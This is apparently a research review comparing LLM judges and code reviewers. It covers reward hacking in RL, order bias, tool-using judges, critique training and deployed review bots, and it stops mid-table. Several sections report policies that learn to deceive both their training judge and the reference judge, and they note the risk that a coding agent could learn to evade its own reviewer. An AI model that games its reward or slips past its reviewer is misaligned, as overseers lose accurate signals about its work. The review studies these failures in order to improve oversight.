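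To detect reward hacking, researchers need ratings from a reference judge that isn't used to train the policy. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's ratings fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. But this method measures quality only as well as the reference judge does.

### Reasoning judges and a reference that was deceived

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained three policies on their Qwen3 judges, which included both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reference was gpt-oss-120b, which had also supplied the judges' labels. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. With a reasoning judge, a full run took about 120 hours on 64 A100 chips, half of which only ran the judge.

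The judges scored single answers from 0 to 9. Whole-number scores would have produced many ties, so the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward would be 7.4.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually reward hacked severely. Most earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference's ratings rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, those ratings peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with a 14B judge. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented the fall.

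When policies were trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference's ratings of their answers kept rising until the end of training. The ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had found a new way to raise them. The researchers inspected 100 examples from the Llama policy trained on the 4B judge and found that it had learned to write answers that consistently deceived both the judge and the reference. The reference was already prompted to give very low ratings to answers crafted to win a high score, and more specific warnings didn't help.

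The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2% and below o3's 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with an 8B pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. A small model from 2024 can't really match o3 on hard technical problems, so these scores mostly measure how badly the answers fooled GPT-4.1. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark.

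The reasoning judges therefore held up only in the sense that the reference went on agreeing with them.

### Copying the reference's reasoning

Liu and colleagues also varied how the judges learned to reason. In one experiment they skipped the stage where judges imitate the reference's written reasoning, and in another they had the reference reason more briefly, so the judges learned to do the same. The table gives agreement scores for fixed answers, with 100 being perfect.

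| Trained judge | Agreement with the reference | How the reference rated the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated brief reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the policies from long reasoning |
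| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers is a poor predictor of how policies trained on it turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained on it still ended badly. The 4B judge that imitated long reasoning had almost the same agreement as the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, but the policies trained on them turned out very differently. Judge size still mattered, because policies trained on a 1.7B reasoning judge also declined, though less than those trained on a 1.7B judge without reasoning.

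One explanation is that a judge trained only on scores learns to match the reference's verdicts in its own way and so has different weaknesses. Answers that exploit those weaknesses don't score well with the reference. A judge that imitates the reference's reasoning probably shares more of its weaknesses, so an answer that fools one is likely to fool the other. On this view, distillation made the judge a closer copy of the reference without making it much harder to fool. The results are also consistent with Liu and colleagues' more hopeful conclusion that supervising a judge's reasoning may be critical.

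Other evidence favours supervising the judge's reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities found that judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They rewarded a judge both for correct verdicts and for reasoning that matched people's, and the policy trained on it improved by 7% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2. However, Liu and colleagues' policy used deception to score well on the same test, so a higher score is weak evidence of better writing.

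### When short verdicts trained better writers

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result for creative writing. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but training with their answer-only judges, which output just a verdict, usually produced better policies.

The policies learned through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. The program dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out, and the policy learned to favour the preferred story in the rest. A short piece of algebra explains why a judge's overall error rate isn't enough to predict the effect. Let Δ measure how much more strongly the policy favours the better story than a frozen copy of the model does. The loss is

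−log σ(βΔ) with the right label, and −log σ(−βΔ) with the wrong one

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The gradients of these two losses differ by β∇Δ, which depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different stories.

The reference was the same 32B model, trained on Reddit votes, that had supplied the judges' labels. Its comparisons were used to give each saved version of a policy an Elo rating, where a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The table shows the Elo lead of the best version trained with an answer-only judge over the best version trained with a reasoning judge.

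| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge was ahead in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excluded zero. Its average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. But there was only one training run for each combination, and the intervals cover only the uncertainty from resampling the comparisons. Repeating the training could change the results by more than the intervals indicate.

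Policies trained on reasoning judges also ended training further below their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

More training did not always make a judge better for training a policy. A 4B reasoning judge's accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step judge was stronger.

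A high rating from this reference doesn't guarantee good or varied writing. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only version shared the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best versions in two settings. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with an interval of 42% to 63%. The Elo leads in those settings, 135 and 269 points, would imply a win rate of about 75%. The second judge used different criteria and compared each pair in only one order, but the advantage seems to depend heavily on which model is judging.

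### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on labels alone, and those judges failed. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained this way. In their study, only the judges that had first imitated the reference's reasoning did well. Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing study had no such judges because its reference gave verdicts without reasoning.

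The type of reference may matter even more. In each study, the judges that did best worked like the reference. The reference gpt-oss-120b reasons at length, and it gave its highest ratings to policies trained with reasoning judges. The Reddit reference answers immediately, and it usually preferred policies trained with judges that did the same. Raychev and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they didn't test. When a policy's stories drift far from the training examples, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the Qwen3 models they came from, and the answer-only judges and their reference may share those preferences.

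The tasks and training methods also differed. Liu and colleagues used a broad mix of requests, judged single answers and trained for up to 1,200 steps. In the creative-writing runs, the judges compared pairs of stories and training lasted about 460 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies made their fastest gains after step 700, so a shorter experiment might have missed them, although steps in the two studies involve different amounts of training.

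A better test would train both kinds of judge on labels from both kinds of reference, then have each reference, as well as people, rate all the policies. Neither study used human ratings of the policies' answers, so neither shows which judge leads to answers people would prefer. Neither study used a very large prompted reasoning model, such as R1, as the judge when training a policy.

### Does judge training make a judge easier to exploit?

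In some experiments, trained judges did worse than untrained ones once the model being trained against them began to adapt. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They studied judges that check whether a maths answer matches a known solution, and used them only when a rule-based checker had rejected the answer. They took a 1.5B model distilled from R1 and trained it on filtered judgments. On fixed answers, training raised the share of its approvals that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it approved from 49% to 62%.

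The trained judge was a worse source of reward than the untrained one. After about 450 steps, the policy learned to exploit the trained judge, and the policy's maths deteriorated. Its best average over six maths tests was 55.6% with the trained judge, 57.3% with the untrained judge and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone. The policy showed no sign of exploiting the untrained judge in the same experiment, but this may be only because it was too weak to find that judge's flaws. Huang and colleagues fooled the untrained judge easily when they tested it directly. A different trained judge, which had 3 billion parameters and gave its verdict without reasoning, stayed accurate throughout training.

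*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar contrast between larger judges. RRM-32B, a trained reasoning judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general model with no judge training, had similar benchmark scores. Each was then used to reward a policy during training, and both policies' rewards rose steadily. The policy trained on Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained on RRM-32B collapsed, a difference the judges' benchmark scores did not predict. The two judges also differ in size and starting model, so judge training may not be the cause.

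Raychev and colleagues compared trained and off-the-shelf 4B judges by using each to train a 4B policy. With answer-only judges, the policy peaked at 961 Elo with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one, and the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout. With reasoning judges, the peaks were 803 and 542, but by step 460 the trained judge's policy had fallen to 501, while the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542.

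That late reversal is unreliable because the ratings were swinging by more than the final gap. Ten steps earlier, the trained judge's policy had led by 577 to 414. The decline from 803 is better evidence of a problem. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell by about 300 points.

Liu and colleagues' results favour judge training, at least by the reference's ratings. When they used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it, it soon gave the policies high scores, but their ratings from the reference improved only slightly. However, the policy that learned to deceive the reference was trained using the trained version of the same judge, so a lower rating from the reference may not have meant worse answers.

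*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that the accuracy of large prompted judges, measured beforehand, didn't predict their performance during training. Reasoning helped one of these judges and hurt another.

### Do more capable judges hold up longer?

A judge might fail because it is weak or because the policy is strong relative to it. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of policies and judges on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion, were not trained to judge, and decided whether an answer was correct without reasoning or seeing the solution.

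At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of correct answers. The depth of exploitation is then

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge approves before training and F is the share it approves later. A value of 0 means that the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and 1 means that it approves every wrong answer. The table covers the 0.5B policy. A higher AUC means that the judge's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones better.

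| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers approved at the start | Wrong answers approved in steps 101–150 | Depth h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

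Here a judge's AUC on a fixed test did give some indication of depth. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But the test was less useful for choosing between judges with similar AUCs. Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo-2 7B started with almost the same AUC and ended with depths between 0.67 and 0.85.

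The policies learned little maths from any of these judges. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than about four points. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25% in 150 steps, while the share of its answers that the judge approved rose from 57% to 91%. When Wang instead rewarded the policies for correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5B policy showed no clear gain.

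A wider gap in ability between judge and policy didn't clearly protect the judge. The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge, even though the first pair had the larger gap. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability. The judges were also small, so the results may not carry over to large reasoning models.

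### Sensitivity to the order of the answers

Fixed tests can directly show whether the order of the answers affects a judge. On CodeJudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, changed least. RM-R1's 32B judge and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on programs, repairs and unit tests, so the problem affects both trained judges and prompted reasoning models. Qwen3-32B did better on programs when the correct answer came first, but better on repairs when it came second.

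An order effect can make a judge less accurate when it has to pick the best of several answers. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five candidate programs per problem, and counted a choice as right only if the judge preferred the correct program to every faulty one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. On candidates written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attributed the difference to AceReason's sensitivity to order.

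Scoring each program separately avoids order effects, but when QwQ-32B scored programs from 1 to 5, it gave both programs the same score in 46.6% of pairs. It ranked 46.1% of pairs correctly and 7.3% wrongly. Breaking the ties at random would give an accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when QwQ-32B compared the two programs directly.

Order effects are easier to manage in training than a preference for a particular kind of answer. If a program shuffles the answers, the policy can't control where its answer appears, so the judge's position bias slows learning but the policy can't exploit it. Judging both orders, which takes twice the compute, or training the judge with a consistency reward such as J1's can reduce the error further.

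## How do the two kinds of reviewer serve a team of agents?

In a team of agents, a reviewer often gets a single piece of work with nothing to compare it to, and its findings are useful only if the author can act on them. It may also be able to run the code. Most benchmarks for judges test none of this. No published study appears to have put a trained reasoning judge such as J1 or RM-R1 and a prompted reasoning model into the same agent team and compared the finished work. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, where a model trained for code review raised fewer false alarms than a prompted one. Other experiments test parts of the reviewer's job separately.

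### Scoring one program with no rival

Jiang and colleagues asked ten reasoning models to score single programs from 1 to 5, then compared the scores of the correct and faulty programs in each CodeJudgeBench pair. On average, the two scores tied in about half of the pairs, with a range of 37% to 60% across models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the faulty program higher in 31% of pairs and the correct one higher in only 21%. None of the ten models had been trained as a judge, so the test doesn't show whether such training reduces ties.

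The effect of a tie on an agent team depends on the score. If the buggy time-slot function and a corrected one both get 5, the reviewer approves the bug. If both get 2, the reviewer sends correct code back for needless work. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would suit programs better than a five-point scale, but it wouldn't help a model that can't distinguish the two programs.

Reviewers usually judge code more accurately when they can also read the author's explanation. On programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 pairwise judges were about three points more accurate on average when they saw the full response instead of only the code, and RM-R1's 32B judge gained six points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost three points when it saw the explanations for its own programs.

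### Choosing among several attempts

A team can have the author write several versions for the reviewer to compare. CodeJudgeBench's best-of-five test imitates this, and the judge succeeds only if the correct program beats every faulty one. A judge that guesses would succeed 50% of the time with one faulty candidate and 6% with four. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Judge | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
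|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, prompted | 26.2 | 52.2 |
| RM-R1 14B, trained from it | 32.3 | 52.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 26.5 | 57.7 |
| RM-R1 32B, trained from it | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 37.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 44.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.5 | 81.9 |

On Gemini's programs, judge training looks much better here than in CodeJudgeBench's main results. RM-R1's 32B judge scored 13 points higher than its starting model and slightly higher than QwQ. On Claude's programs, the same judge scored almost seven points lower than its starting model and far lower than QwQ. The trained judges' own prompts may again explain some of this. A team that wants to choose a reviewer this way should test it on programs written by the model whose code it will review.

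### Reviewers that run code

A reviewer that could run the time-slot function would see the bug if it thought to test back-to-back bookings, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11. But running code isn't always possible. *Aletheia* (2026) points out that self-contained programs with test cases are scarce even in curated collections of competition problems, and that automatically written tests often miss cases.

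TIR-Judge, from Google and Emory University, is a judge trained to write and run Python while it judges. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, let the judge alternate between reasoning and code, with the output of each program added to its context. The reward is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

C is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict earns 1 with working code but only 0.1 with code that crashes. On safety and general chat, the judge gets full credit only if it runs no code, which discourages needless calls.

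TIR-Judge has two versions. One is first trained to imitate about 10,000 judgments that Gemini 2.5 Flash made with a Python tool. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, is trained without a teacher model, alternating between reinforcement learning and imitating its own successful judgments, favoring short ones with few tool calls.

In one test case, a user asks for a letter written in all capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, found that the second wasn't all in capitals, and chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without running code and got 23 and 20. It then chose the second answer because it mistook 20 for the larger number.

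The next table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly. The instruction-following column is one of the five parts of PPE Correctness.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | Instruction following | CodeJudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 65.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted, with Python | 65.7 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 86.2 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, with Python | 75.7 | 80.8 | 69.3 | 89.1 |
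| RRM-32B, trained, text only | 75.3 | 60.2 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 74.8 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted, with Python | 78.0 | 84.0 | 66.3 | 90.1 |

Giving Qwen3-8B a Python tool without training it to use one barely changed its PPE score and made it worse at judging code. The stronger Gemini model, also without judge training, gained three points on PPE with the tool but lost three on RewardBench. The loss was partly because it sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit. Small models seem to need training before a tool helps them, while a larger model can make some use of one without it.

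To isolate the effect of code execution, Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without it. The judge that could run code did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. According to the abstract, TIR-Judge beats other reasoning judges by up to 7.7% when comparing pairs of answers and 6.4% when scoring single answers. That lead holds only among judges of similar size. The much larger RRM-32B, which doesn't run code, beats TIR-Judge by seven points on code tasks.

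When judging programs, longer reasoning may help as much as the tool does. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the same base model with reasoning on, but without tools or judge training, judged 71.2% of CodeJudgeBench's program pairs correctly, slightly more than TIR-Judge's 69.3%. The two tests used different prompts and handled answer order differently, so the scores are best treated as equal.

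Judging programs one at a time remains difficult even with training and a tool. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B reached 60.8% accuracy, with half credit for ties, when it scored programs separately on CodeJudgeBench. The prompted Qwen3-8B reached 54.9% without the tool.

The paper also reports that the 8B TIR-Judge reaches 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at picking the best of several answers in RewardBench 2, based on average scores of 73.4 and 76.5. Claude's score appears to come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the paper doesn't mention any tools for it, so TIR-Judge could probably run code while Claude couldn't. The two averages may also have been calculated differently. Claude's five listed subject scores average 75.0, which would put TIR-Judge at 98%.

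TIR-Judge scores higher than Claude on maths (84.1 to 74.9) and on following precise instructions (45.6 to 41.9), where a program can check the answers. It scores about 18 points lower on factual accuracy (64.8 to 82.7), where a Python interpreter doesn't help.

Xu and colleagues also used the 8B TIR-Judge to choose among 16 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a school maths competition. Qwen2.5-32B solved 3 problems with one attempt each, 4 when its most common answer was used, and 13 when the judge chose. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on solved 24, 26 and 25 respectively. A small trained judge can evidently help a weak model a lot but add nothing for a strong one.

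### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Test scores measure whether a reviewer's verdicts are correct, but the agent that wrote the time-slot function needs to know that touching slots stay separate. If the reviewer correctly reports "The code has a logical error" and nothing more, the agent still has to find the error and fix it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how many of the human experts' reasons a judge also gives. In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer and gave four reasons, including that the first omits the product's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer but matched none of the four reasons. It praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the advertisements' length. The larger o3 made the same choice and matched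 three of the reasons.

The two models' verdicts were about equally accurate overall, but o3-mini matched only about half as many of the experts' reasons as the other model did. Even the best of 19 models matched only around 40%. The other 60% may not all be errors, because a reason the experts didn't list can still be valid.

The paper then compares two ways of training a judge with GRPO. One rewards only the verdict, as J1 and RM-R1 do. The other multiplies that reward by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the judge finds more of the experts' points and lists them first. If the experts gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is

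(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the reviewer's first two reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5. If the verdict is wrong, the score is 0 regardless of the reasons.

| Judge | Experts' reasons found, general requests | Experts' reasons found, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Trained on verdicts | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
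| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts improved the verdicts but made its reasons worse. The judge learned to pick a winner and praise it, which was enough to earn the reward. Rewarding the reasons as well improved them on general requests, the domain that supplied the training data, and prevented most of the decline on creative writing.

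Judges that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench when trained on both reasons and verdicts, and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. But the method requires reasons written by experts, which are expensive to collect.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests why judging is prone to this. A maths problem has so many possible answers that a model seldom reaches the right one through bad reasoning, but a model choosing between two answers can be right half the time by luck. In the paper's tests, models often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. When they chose the wrong answer, their critique was almost always wrong too.

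*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports how accurate RM-R1's verdicts are but doesn't evaluate its reasons. The rewards for RM-R1 and J1 also depend on verdicts, so a team would need to check the two models' critiques before passing them to an author.

### Does the critique improve the next draft?

A more direct approach is to reward a reviewer when its advice works. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train such a reviewer, called CTRL, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The reviewer reads a program without running it, describes its strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes and says whether it is correct. The author then revises the program. The reward is 1 if the revision passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise.

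Before this, the reviewer went through an imitation stage. It wrote critiques while it could see the test results, then learned to write such critiques without seeing the results.

The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests after revision. CodeContests and LiveCodeBench are collections of competitive programming problems.

| Reviewer | Author Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | Author GPT-4o, CodeContests | Author GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench |
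|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 8.4 | 20.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10.7 | 21.0 | 34.8 |
| CTRL, trained | 11.8 | 23.0 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, five rounds | 12.5 | 20.6 | 35.2 |
| CTRL, trained, five rounds | 16.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 |

On CodeContests, CTRL, the trained reviewer, helped both authors more than GPT-4o did as a reviewer, although GPT-4o is the stronger programmer. On LiveCodeBench, with GPT-4o as the author, both prompted reviewers did better than CTRL. Training a reviewer with one author therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be the best reviewer for another.

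Reviews can also break working code. Over five rounds with GPT-4o as author on CodeContests, the prompted Qwen reviewer's advice fixed 5.2% of all programs and broke 6.3%, so the author would have done better without it. CTRL's advice fixed 7.9% and broke 3.0%. A reviewer that wrongly criticizes good work does more damage in a team that revises automatically than in one where a person decides whether to revise.

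Judging programs and improving them turned out to be quite different skills. After the imitation stage, the reviewer scored 68.6 at telling correct programs from faulty ones, up from 61.2, but revisions based on its advice passed no more often than with the untrained reviewer (8.4%). Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate to 11.8% but barely changed the judging score (69.1), so a benchmark that scored only the reviewer's verdicts would have missed nearly all the benefit of this second stage.

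Xie and colleagues also gave test results to the untrained Qwen reviewer. Revisions based on its critiques passed 11.8% of the time, the same as with CTRL, which saw no test results. When the author received the raw results without a critique, the rate was only 9.0%. A team that already has good tests could get as much from a prompted reviewer that sees the results as from a trained reviewer that doesn't. The experiments didn't include a prompted reasoning model such as R1, so whether long reasoning could also replace the training remains untested.

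Another option is to train the model that writes the code to review code as well. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed practice at judging solutions into the reinforcement learning of a 4B programming model. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model trained on critiques alone was worse at programming than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

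### Do judges agree with developers?

Developers want more from code than passing tests. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers' real choices between two pieces of AI-written code. The choices came from autocompletion in an editor, requested edits and programming chats. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with the developer in both orders of presentation. Guessing would give 25%.

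| Judge | Autocompletion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 1 70B, trained judge | 46.0 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| Skywork Critic 70B, trained judge | 48.6 | 32.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 46.4 | 31.8 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 41.0 | 28.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 51.4 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 55.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |

General models led in all three settings, and much of their lead came from more consistently giving the same verdict when the order of a pair was swapped. When Mittal and colleagues counted only the pairs on which a judge's verdict stayed the same, the best judge agreed with developers 68% of the time on autocompletion, 56% on edits and 67% on chat. Trained judges scored highest on edits and chat by that measure, though each judge was scored on a different set of pairs.

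Skywork Critic was trained from a Llama-3.1 70B model, so comparing the two shows what the training changed. In chat, Skywork Critic gave stable verdicts on about 83% of pairs, compared with 42% for the prompted Llama. But on those stable pairs, it agreed with developers 62% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama.

This study tested older or simpler specialized judges, not J1, RM-R1 or DeepSeek-GRM, so its results are weak evidence about judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The developers' own choices also partly limit agreement. On 30 examples from each of three settings, the majority of human annotators agreed with the original developer's choice 83%, 67% and 70% of the time.

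In chat, the judges favored longer explanations, while the developers favored shorter ones. In autocompletion, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. A team could include developers' preferences like these in a prompted reviewer's instructions.

### Code reviewers in use

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes the closest thing to a direct comparison. The company says it trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, specifically to review code. The model explores the codebase and runs the code and its tests. Experienced engineers rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects and found them incorrect or unimportant less often than GPT-5's.

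Some of that advantage comes from access rather than training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found many serious problems when it saw only the changed lines, but also raised many false alarms. When it had access to the whole codebase and could run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which was trained for review, did better still, but it also had extra training in writing code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to review.

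CodeRabbit's *GPT-5 Codex*, a small test by a company that sells code reviews, supports the same conclusion. The trained model made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5, and each comment was about 35% more likely to be useful. If half of GPT-5's comments were useful (an assumed figure), then for every 100 comments GPT-5 made, the trained model would make 68. Useful comments would fall from 50 to about 46, and the others from 50 to about 22. On a set of hard cases, the trained model found 64% of the problems and GPT-5 found 60%, a difference too small to show which is better at finding them.

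OpenAI chose to accept a few more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. On average, a comment with a 20% chance of being right then wastes a minute of the developer's time, while one with a 50% chance saves 20 minutes. The reviewer should comment if the chance of being right is above about 21%.

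Oversensitivity is less of a problem in a judge that supplies rewards during training than in a reviewer. Such a judge also often has extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer has to infer what the developer meant. OpenAI therefore treats the two as separate training tasks. J1 and DeepSeek-GRM were both developed largely to supply rewards, which is a reason for caution about using either as a reviewer.

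At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. The comments that don't lead to a change aren't all false alarms, because an author may agree with a comment and still leave the code unchanged.

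The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model. In a talk about the system, Trębacz called this a risk because the agent could learn to write code that the reviewer doesn't flag. The reviewer remained about as effective on the agent's code as on people's, but when it had less reasoning time, its detection of known bugs fell faster on the agent's code than on people's. Trębacz also said that review comments are hard to grade, and recalled one that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right.

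Anthropic's reviewer uses a team of agents that read a code change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves (*Set up Code Review for Claude Code*). *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, doesn't mention any special training for review. The share of the company's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

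Engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because engineers can ignore a finding without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

*The Verification Stack* (2026), from the coding-agent company OpenHands, reports that the average time to merge a change fell by 58% after the company introduced a review bot. There was no control group, so other factors may have contributed.

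### When does training pay for itself?

The cost of the training run can be small. Xu and colleagues put it at about $690 for TIR-Judge-Zero 8B and $340 for the version with a teacher. Whether training saves money depends on the number of reviews:

N = T / (p − t − d × L)

N is the number of reviews needed to break even on the training cost, T. A review costs p with the prompted model and t with the trained one. The trained reviewer misses d additional serious bugs per review compared with the prompted one, and each of those misses costs L. The examples below use 5 cents for p and 1 cent for t. All the figures except the $690 are assumed.

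| Case | Training cost | Extra bugs missed | Cost per missed bug | Reviews to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
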